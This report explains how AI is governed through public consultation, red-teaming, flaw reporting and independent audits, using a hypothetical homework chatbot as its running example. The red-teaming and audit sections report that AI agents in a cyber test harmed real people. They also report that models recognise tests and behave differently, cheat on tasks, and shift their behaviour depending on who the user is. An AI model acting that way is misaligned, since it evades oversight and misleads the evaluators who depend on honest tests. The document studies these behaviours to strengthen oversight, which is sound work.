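Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that the forums repeatedly found that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. This is useful to know, but almost any product with a clear notice would be compatible with it. OpenAI's rankings could at least contradict a particular rule. Asking where users see the most value is close to market research. To show that a forum had influence, a company would have to identify a decision it would have made differently without the forum.

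### Why consultation is hard for these companies

A general-purpose model has no fixed community of users or neighbours for a company to consult. Groves's interviewees got clear feedback from conversations about a specific product. One interviewee had assembled members of the public to discuss AI models in general, but the exercise lacked focus and the company saw little use in it. OpenAI's sample answers are a sensible response to this problem. In hindsight, Huang and colleagues also thought they could have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour.

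Release schedules leave little time for consultation. Groves's interviewees in research teams had more freedom to try such methods than people with product deadlines. OpenAI usually keeps the Model Spec no more than three months ahead of its models' current behavior, so a slow consultation could end after the models have learned the rule in question. If opinions also change quickly, one consultation won't be enough. Participants seem to understand this, since in one of the OpenAI-funded projects, 85% on average supported a clause calling for regular updates to the policy.

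Companies also rarely want to show the public an unannounced product, so participants usually judge general principles or older systems. For example, OpenAI's participants ranked some answers that the company had generated before it changed how its models handle risky requests. One of Groves's interviewees worried that even publishing the details of a consultation method could give away intellectual property.

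Participants may also be giving free labour to a company that profits from it, whether they label data, describe discrimination they have suffered or volunteer at a public red-teaming event. Groves's interviewees were particularly worried about exploiting people from marginalised groups. Ubuntu-AI, one of the teams with an OpenAI grant, built a platform that pays African creatives for helping machines learn about their designs. Paying participants also makes it easier for people who can't afford an unpaid afternoon to take part.

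The most serious obstacle is that companies have no general duty to respond to public feedback. OpenAI says such feedback has led to many changes in its Model Spec, but people inside the company approve the final text.

### Influence or just legitimacy?

Critics call consultation without influence "participation washing". Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in AI labs gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting impact on the companies. One interviewee described how a company could talk to some Black people, hear that a product was fine and declare itself fair.

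OpenAI's exercise partly supports the critics. The company reworded its political rule to clarify a policy it already had, but turned down the request for more tailored political content, which would have changed the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, and this rule has the highest level. The company also never checked the final proposals with participants.

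But OpenAI had a good reason to refuse. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a persuasive letter to one voter looks harmless in a way that a million of them do not. Adopting whatever a survey favoured would be a bad use of consultation. OpenAI explained some of its refusals, which is more than most of Groves's interviewees could report. The experiment with Claude's constitution gave the public much more influence, over nearly the whole list of principles, but only in a research model.

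Public consultation has had a modest influence so far, and the companies have decided where to allow it. They have asked how chatbots and agents should behave or what people should use them for, not whether a model is ready for release. Huang and colleagues warn that their own method doesn't cover a company's organisational decisions and could distract people from them.

### Keeping a record that other tools can use

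For the homework chatbot, consultation could identify more harms for the impact assessment, help set tolerable failure rates and supply questions for testers. Failure rates are the hardest to discuss, because few parents have an opinion on whether 1 in 1,000 is too high. A count is easier to judge. If the chatbot has 200,000 conversations a month about painkiller doses, that rate means about 200 dangerous answers a month. Parents might want a lower number, or they might want the chatbot to send every such question to a pharmacist, which would change the design.

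OpenAI's study shows how consultation can produce test material. Participants explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for scoring answers, and the company published the data. Because OpenAI selected the requests used in the study, testers who reuse the data should add requests from other sources to cover any subjects the company overlooked.

None of this will reach the next team unless the company records what it did with each contribution. A few entries for the homework chatbot might look like this:

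| Contribution | Decision | Reason | Next use |
|---|---|---|---|
| School nurse: pupils take caffeine tablets before exams | Accepted | The assessment covered only painkillers | New harm in the impact assessment |
| Parents: 200 dangerous answers a month is too many | Limit lowered to 1 in 10,000 | Referrals to pharmacists make this achievable | Threshold for testers and auditors |
| Pupils: 14 questions in their own slang | 11 accepted | The other three were duplicates | Test questions |
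| Parents: alert us whenever our child asks about medicines | Refused | Teenagers might stop asking | Review after three months of use |

For the second entry, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 as strongly as 3,000 such conversations support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Huang and colleagues came close to this kind of record by publishing the anonymised contributions and the code they used to build the constitution. Mushkani (2025) goes further in *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations*, proposing that community reports could oblige the operators of an image generator to fix a problem. The obligation would apply once the reports passed a set score combining severity, number of reporters, representativeness and evidence. Mushkani has tested the scheme only on simulated reports, and a company would have to agree to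 be bound by it.

The record should include rejected suggestions as well as accepted ones. If a teenager is later poisoned after asking the chatbot about tablets, an investigator could see that parents had asked for an alert, who rejected the request, and whether the promised review took place.

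## Red-teaming and reports of flaws from outside

The impact assessment and the consultation have given the maker of the homework chatbot a list of harms, 11 questions in teenagers' slang, and a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations about painkiller doses. But nobody has yet tried to make the chatbot fail. Red-teamers do this before release, and outsiders continue after release by reporting the flaws they find.

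The term "red team" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and American planners later called the side that played the Soviet Union the red team. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount this history and complain that many AI companies use red teams only to look for faults in systems they have already built, whereas red teams used to challenge whole plans, including the assumptions behind them.

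### One exercise from start to finish

The company first chooses a specific harm. "Unsafe medical advice" is too broad for two weeks' work, so the company might choose an example from its assessment, such as a teenager who swallows too much of a painkiller after asking the chatbot about it. Testers will look for answers that recommend excessive doses or could otherwise lead to the same result.

Next the company recruits testers, including a pharmacist, who knows which products contain the same drug, and a school nurse, who knows how pupils describe what they have taken. Majumdar and colleagues report that most company red-teamers have limited knowledge of languages, culture, law or ethics, and that most testing takes place in English. They also warn that the work can harm testers psychologically, which is a good reason to leave the testing to adults and collect questions from 15-year-olds,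 as the company did in its consultation.

The company then decides which version the testers use, whether they reach it through the pupils' app or a programming interface, and what they may publish. The rules also have to protect people who never agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists the changes it made before resuming, including live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

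Testers might explore freely for part of the test and work through a fixed list for the rest. They save every conversation, including those in which the chatbot behaved well, because a count of failures means little without the number of attempts. They also repeat important questions, since a generative model can answer the same question differently each time.

Graders need written rules before they see any results. Suppose the chatbot gives the correct maximum dose but doesn't mention that a common cold remedy contains the same drug. Someone has to decide in advance whether that is a failure. If two graders working separately keep disagreeing, the rule is unclear, and the failure rate will depend on who did the grading.

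Once problems are found, Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each one, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new one. They regard red-teaming without those steps as a performance. To retest the homework chatbot, the team would repeat the questions that caused failures, try new variations on them, and add some harmless questions about medicines. The harmless questions would show whether the chatbot now refuses to discuss medicines at all, which is the easiest way to stop bad advice but would fail pupils who need to be told to call an ambulance.

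### What experts, crowds and machines find

Specialists are best at finding out how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) reports that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system they tested remained vulnerable. That figure does not show how often an ordinary pupil will get a bad answer.

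Crowds bring more variety to testing. More than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) draws on earlier research in which everyday users found failures that experts had overlooked, because some failures appear only in particular circumstances. AISI studied how people check whether they are talking to a machine. In ambiguous situations only 31% asked directly, and people's questions were far more diverse than machine-written ones. AISI calculated that the wording of the questions explained 26–37% of the variation in models' responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. If a company tests its chatbot with a few hundred similar questions, the results may therefore reflect the wording of those questions more than the chatbot's general behaviour.

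Automation allows far larger tests. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent nonprofit lab, published a study of how chatbots respond to people in mental health crises. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations, with over a million messages. They tested 77 variants of models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies had released between May 2024 and July 2026, and looked at 14 behaviours. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but sometimes struggled with less clear situations, such as creative writing about suicide.

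Machines played the users, since it would be cruel to ask volunteers to hold 50,000 such conversations. However, Park and colleagues warn that automated testers overlook harms specific to one field and may share the blind spots of the models they test. Transluce reduced this problem by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people seek mental health support from ChatGPT and Claude. Those companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the apps that most people use. Both arrangements make the results more credible, but they depended on the goodwill of the companies whose products were being tested.

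### Dividing the work between people and AI

Park and colleagues combined human and automated testing of AI shopping assistants. In their system, AI agents suggest things to try, flag possible failures and draft the report, while a person decides what to test, what counts as a failure and what to submit. Seventy-one people used the system both with and without the agents. With the agents, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals explored a wider range of attacks.

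However, people did less of the judging than the design intended. They often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with little change, and its suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. If the AI regularly misses one kind of unsafe answer, its mistakes will appear in the report under a person's name. The homework company could ask graders to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This would take longer but would show how often the two disagree.

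Park and colleagues also showed the resulting records to four people who work on responsible AI in industry. They wanted to know what the testers had covered, whether they could reproduce a successful attack after a fix, and how well the auditing agents performed. Four people is a very small sample, but anyone who has to act on another team's findings would probably ask the same questions.

### When testers find nothing

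If testers find no failures, the chatbot may be safe, or they may have missed the kinds of conversation in which it fails. 30,000 test conversations without a failure are evidence of a failure rate below a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if they resemble real ones. Suppose that one real conversation in 200 involves taking a painkiller with alcohol, and that the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in half of those. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 400, or 25 times the limit. If none of the testers thought to ask about alcohol, they could hold 3 million conversations without finding this failure.

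Graders miss failures too. AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Red-teamers should be equally careful about what they claim. Other people can use a statement like "We found four failures in 30,000 conversations, none of which mentioned alcohol", but no number of tests could support the claim that the chatbot is safe.

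### Models that recognise a test

Testers assume that a system will behave in use as it did in the test, but that assumption is getting weaker because models can often tell the two apart. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, which found that leading models were surprisingly good at this. AISI published newer results in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

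A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it does act. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of which way those choices shifted, or by how much.

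The effect could be large. Suppose the homework chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, ten times the limit, but recognises 96% of test conversations and answers safely in all of those. Testers would see a failure in only 1 of 25,000 conversations (0.04 × 0.001). A run of 30,000 would show no failures about 30% of the time (e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30). If the chatbot couldn't recognise tests, a run of that length with no failures would be practically impossible.

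That is a worst case, and the evidence from real models is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an artificial task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

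Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap at OpenAI between how models behave in safety tests and in real use. All six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look less safe than it is, and testers can't assume that the failure rate they measured will hold in ordinary use.

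Testers' identities can also affect the results. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for Transluce (August 2026), describes experiments in which Claude was given the same tasks with 280 different user identities. These were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented colleagues of theirs, 70 celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10.

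Those averages are small, but some individuals produced much larger shifts. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious when it came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when it came from the linguist Emily Bender. The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users.

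Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to detect that it is behaving differently because of who the user is. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of the reasoning that Zhong and colleagues examined. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The invented colleagues produced weaker shifts than the famous people did, so an unknown red-teamer probably has less effect than Askell. Still, testers can easily use ordinary-looking accounts instead of company email addresses.

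Researchers disagree about how far watching real use would help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him as admitting, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field." For now it makes sense to sample real use and also search for problems in advance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

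### Is it still security theatre?

In 2024, Feffer and four colleagues surveyed company red-teaming exercises and research papers for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found wide differences in what people tested, how they tested it and which decisions the results informed, and the purpose was often vague. They thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to security theatre.

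Red-teaming has improved in some respects. Transluce named the behaviours it was testing and counted the conversations. AISI has measured how long safeguards hold out, so readers can compare one generation of models with the next. Progress on repairing flaws is harder to see. Majumdar and colleagues still warned of performative exercises in 2025, and Krywko reported in September 2026 that AI auditors still had no agreed standard of rigour. Models' ability to recognise tests has also made even well-designed exercises harder to interpret. A company that announces it has red-teamed a model but publishes no purpose, method or results can still fairly be accused of theatre.

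### Flaw reports

After release, many more people can find weaknesses. Suppose a school nurse notices that the homework chatbot gives bad advice about caffeine tablets. Nobody needs to have taken any for this to be worth reporting. A useful flaw report identifies the system, describes the problem and who it could affect, and gives the steps to reproduce it, with evidence. The nurse might write:

> On 3 March, in Leeds, I used the phone app of Homework chatbot 2.1 and asked it five times how many caffeine tablets a 15-year-old could take before an exam. Three answers exceeded the maximum on the packet. I have attached screenshots and have not made this public.

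In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know that developers had reporting channels. One form had 53 fields and another had 7. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Most recorded the model's name but not other details developers said they needed, such as its version and how and where the user accessed it.

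The nurse also has to work out whom to tell. The chatbot runs on another developer's model, so either company could be at fault, and other products built on the same model may have the same flaw. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop where Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described the same uncertainty about flaws that affect deployers as well as the developer. Some flaws affect models from several developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the person who finds such a flaw has to fill in each developer's form.

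Their own system, FLARE-AI, replaces those forms with a single one that has six required fields and optional ones for more detail. If the report names a model, the software adds the relevant developers, security bodies and databases to the distribution list, and the reporter chooses who receives it. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can feed it into their own systems. The form doesn't accept child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and directs people to the proper authorities instead.

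OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. It doesn't oblige anyone to act on a report, and Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

Companies can't easily tell a researcher testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers from someone who wants to use those answers. Terms of service commonly forbid both, so a tester may lose an account or face a legal threat. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others described how fear of these consequences discouraged researchers from testing models and publishing what they found. Existing legal protections were written with software security in mind. According to Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the workshop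 that the law should also explicitly cover research into bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. The nurse's report about caffeine tablets concerns a harmful output, so the existing protections might not cover her.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a fuller scheme. Testers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of every kind of flaw and offer a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish testers who followed the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI now provides the standard report and much of the infrastructure, but only developers can promise the safe harbour.

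They have adopted it only in part. According to the 2024 paper, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta offered some protection, mainly for security research, but Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. The programmes that Longpre and colleagues compared in 2026 also have limits. Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes cover vulnerabilities. Google's covers three of its four categories of prompt attack, and Google sends complaints about content elsewhere. A promise that covers only security research wouldn't clearly protect the nurse.

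Companies reasonably worry that people they catch misusing a model will claim to be researchers. Rules of conduct can deal with much of this, for example by limiting how much harmful material testers may collect and requiring them to report flaws to the company promptly. Someone outside the company should hear appeals, since the company has an interest in the outcome. Experience in software security is another reason to protect outside testers, because their reports have greatly accelerated companies' repairs, according to research that Longpre and colleagues cite. But repairs to AI are harder to confirm. A model may fail once in 500 attempts, so the tester and the company can honestly disagree about whether a fix worked.

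### Records that an auditor can use

Months later, an auditor may ask whether the homework chatbot met its limit of 1 in 10,000. The red team's results can serve as evidence only if the company kept the prompts, the versions, the grading rules and the failures.

With the full prompts and answers, an auditor can discover that nobody asked about alcohol. The version record has to cover the underlying model and the company's instructions to it, because changing either could mean that pupils are using a different product from the one the team tested. Dated grading rules let the auditor regrade a sample and check whether the company relaxed its definition of a dangerous answer after seeing the results. The record should also list the accounts the testers used and any signs that the model detected the test.

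Companies have the most reason to discard records of the chatbot's failures, which are embarrassing and could help the other side in a lawsuit. But an auditor needs these records to repeat an attack and see whether the repair worked. Some would help people misuse the chatbot, so the company shouldn't publish them all, but it can store them securely and control who reads them. If it deletes them, the auditor will have to take the company's word that it fixed the problems.

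## Independent audits: what auditors can see and how sure they can be

The homework chatbot's limit on dangerous answers is one of several claims an auditor might check. The company and the developer that supplies its model also claim, for example, that the model won't repeat private information, or that someone would stop a release if the tests went badly. Each claim needs different evidence, and readers need to know how much of the auditor's conclusion depends on statements from the company that the auditor hasn't verified.

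### Three things to audit

Mökander and colleagues (2023) propose three layers of audit. A governance audit covers who is responsible for what at the developer, how the developer manages risk and whether it keeps a record of its decisions. A model audit covers properties such as the model's truthfulness and resistance to attack. An application audit covers whether a product does what its makers intended and complies with the law, and how it affects people over time.

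An auditor who checks a chatbot's advice about painkillers is doing an application audit. A model auditor might study the underlying model without knowing about the chatbot. A governance auditor would visit the developer and might ask whether it warns customers before changing the model.

Dividing the work gives each auditor a manageable task, but readers may take a clean result in one layer to mean that the whole company is sound. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. Its proposal covers developers of "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the most capable.

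They describe four ways to make this error. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product while a riskier internal version runs elsewhere with fewer safeguards. The company may change its settings after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help to carry it out once someone connects it to other software. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its stored model badly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

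Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to relate every finding to the company as a whole. They also want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware, which has no layer of its own in the 2023 scheme. Records of how a company used its chips could reveal a training run it never mentioned.

Auditors also need criteria, and frontier AI has no generally accepted set that is detailed enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing on laws, standards and companies' own commitments. They want auditors to set their questions and pass marks before seeing any results, but still be free to follow up on surprises. The homework company made this easier by writing down a number, but agreeing in advance on what would count as a healthy safety culture is much harder.

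### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
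|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several versions through a programming interface, a few internal documents, some interviews | Most of what the company says | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some view of the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
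| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has invented a way to cheat that the designers have never heard of | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

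The cost figures are loose estimates, which the proposal itself describes as very uncertain.

A level 1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. After three weeks, the auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But they probably wouldn't discover it if staff were ignoring a written policy.

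At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. This can reveal that the company was careless or reported only its favourable results. The auditor could also confirm that the company followed its own rule for approving a release.

At level 3, auditors can examine any part of the company and watch major decisions as they happen, so they should uncover most concealment. At level 4, auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying hard to cheat. This level is based partly on the verification of arms control treaties and would need governments to take part.

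Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These targets are realistic, but neither level can reliably detect fraud. Audit conclusions at these levels are least reliable when a company has something to hide, which is when the public most needs an auditor. Auditors can partly remedy this without new technology by drawing an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

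### What more access buys

The four levels are based on the assumption that auditors can be more certain when they see more. Developers resist giving access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. To find out how much access helps, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access together with data (the number of queries an auditor can make) and computing power.

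The researchers simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They gave the probe a fixed amount of each resource, trained it on examples with known answers, and scored it on examples it hadn't seen. They did this 64 times for every combination of resources, with different random choices each time. Combinations with the same score form a curve, like a contour line on a map. If one curve connects "little access, many queries" with "much access, few queries", then more queries can make up for less access.

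Access meant how far into the model the probe reached. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. At the next, it received the numerical scores behind the answer. Further levels exposed the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate calculations between question and answer, starting with the layer nearest the answer. Computing power meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

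| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size in parameters | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Mean absolute error |
| Detect a substituted response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | AUROC |
| Detect a lie | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | AUROC |

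AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

**Fairness.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

> gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.60 and women 0.45, the gap is 0.15. An auditor who estimates 0.11 has made an error of 0.04. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

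**Manipulation.** A dishonest developer might answer an auditor's query with the model's response to some other input. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes that reversed the model's prediction but showed similar confidence, so that they looked plausible. A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or parameters it had. On average, adding the score behind the prediction raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the layer nearest the input by 0.05, and the middle layer by almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.7, although that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

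**Lies.** The language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly without those instructions. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and 0.06 with it.

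More data didn't quite make up for the missing access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts but no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

The averages also hide differences between models. With only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the score by 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. On Mistral, enough data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

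The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model claiming not to know the answer when a user had harmful intentions. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On a task where models changed their answers to avoid harm, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored close to chance. More access or data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned quirks of the lies they were trained on. An auditor who reports that a model passed a lie-detection test should name the kind of lie tested.

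Data and computing power can replace access only when the model's answers contain the information the auditor wants. They do for the fairness gap but not for substituted predictions. Lie detection falls between these cases, and how well data and computing power can replace access there depends on the model. The homework chatbot's limit on dangerous answers concerns its outputs, so 30,000 realistic conversations could be more useful than inspecting the model's internals. But an auditor who suspects that the company is sending test questions to a safer model needs deeper access.

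Goyal and colleagues recommend specifying access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. Regulators and companies could use this approach when they negotiate. If a developer refuses to reveal its model's internals, an auditor studying bias could ask to run many more queries instead. That would also let more outside auditors do useful work without the kind of access employees have.

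Auditors shouldn't use these numbers to calculate how much of one resource can replace another in a real audit. Goyal and colleagues could train the probes only because they already knew which responses were dishonest, and real auditors seldom know this. In two of the three tasks, the models under audit were tiny classifiers with five inputs. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform, although a better design might achieve more with the same resources. The probes also couldn't interview an engineer, read a decision log or choose their next question based on the last answer. Much of the difference between higher and lower assurance levels is that kind of access, which the experiment didn't measure.

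### Working inside the company

Embedded assessments give outside evaluators employee-like access, usually in the developer's own offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this is particularly useful for studying how developers use their own AI. A company's internal agents may write code, run experiments and train other models with fewer restrictions than a public chatbot, and an outsider testing the public product can't see any of this.

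Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal meat inspector present.

Working on site can also protect a company's secrets. The developer can give evaluators supervised rooms and company laptops instead of sending them passwords over the internet. Evaluators can compare written procedures with what they see, and ask an engineer straight away about anything that doesn't fit. But they may overhear secrets that have nothing to do with their work. Employees may censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels evaluators can't read.

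Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle, and recommend answers:

1. **What can the evaluators examine?** At a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models stay aligned with their developers' intentions during training and use.
2. **How do they gather information?** From systems, staff and documents together, with the same access as employees who do similar work. The company should give a specific reason for any refusal.
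3. **How long does the assessment last?** It should be continuous where possible. The alternatives are a fixed period or one that ends when the evaluators have enough evidence.
4. **When does it take place?** If it can't be continuous, at regular intervals, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes.
5. **What terms govern it?** A prior agreement on access, security, the evaluators' independence and their legal protection.
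6. **What do the evaluators publish?** A detailed report at least every quarter, from which the developer can remove only narrowly defined sensitive information.
7. **Who hears about serious problems?** A named senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, a government body should hear about grave problems that the company leaves unresolved.

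The length of an assessment affects the answers to most other questions about an audit. The company and the evaluators can plan for a fixed period, but they have to choose its length before the evaluators understand the systems. If something unexpected turns up in the last week, the evaluators may not investigate it. Continuous access lets them investigate it and later check whether a fix still works. But continuous access requires staff from the few qualified organisations, and evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the company.

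A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may wait until it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would prevent that, but they might leave the company no time to vet visitors or arrange secure access. Regular reviews, with extra ones after agreed events, seem a sensible compromise, although evaluators usually have to rely on the company to report those events.

Auditors have little practical experience with embedded assessments so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic assessing part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents. The next embedded assessment, at OpenAI, was an incident investigation. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限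 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

### METR tests Anthropic's own assessment

METR's October 2026 review shows what an auditor can learn from a company's own risk assessment. Anthropic's assessment, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend.

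Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout their behaviour without the company knowing. Two claims about safeguards say that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is unknown and pervasive. The other claims cover the harm expected from known and context-dependent misalignment, deliberately engineered misalignment, and whether the company has considered the right threats. Separating the claims lets a reviewer accept some and reject others.

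In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the access that Anthropic announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

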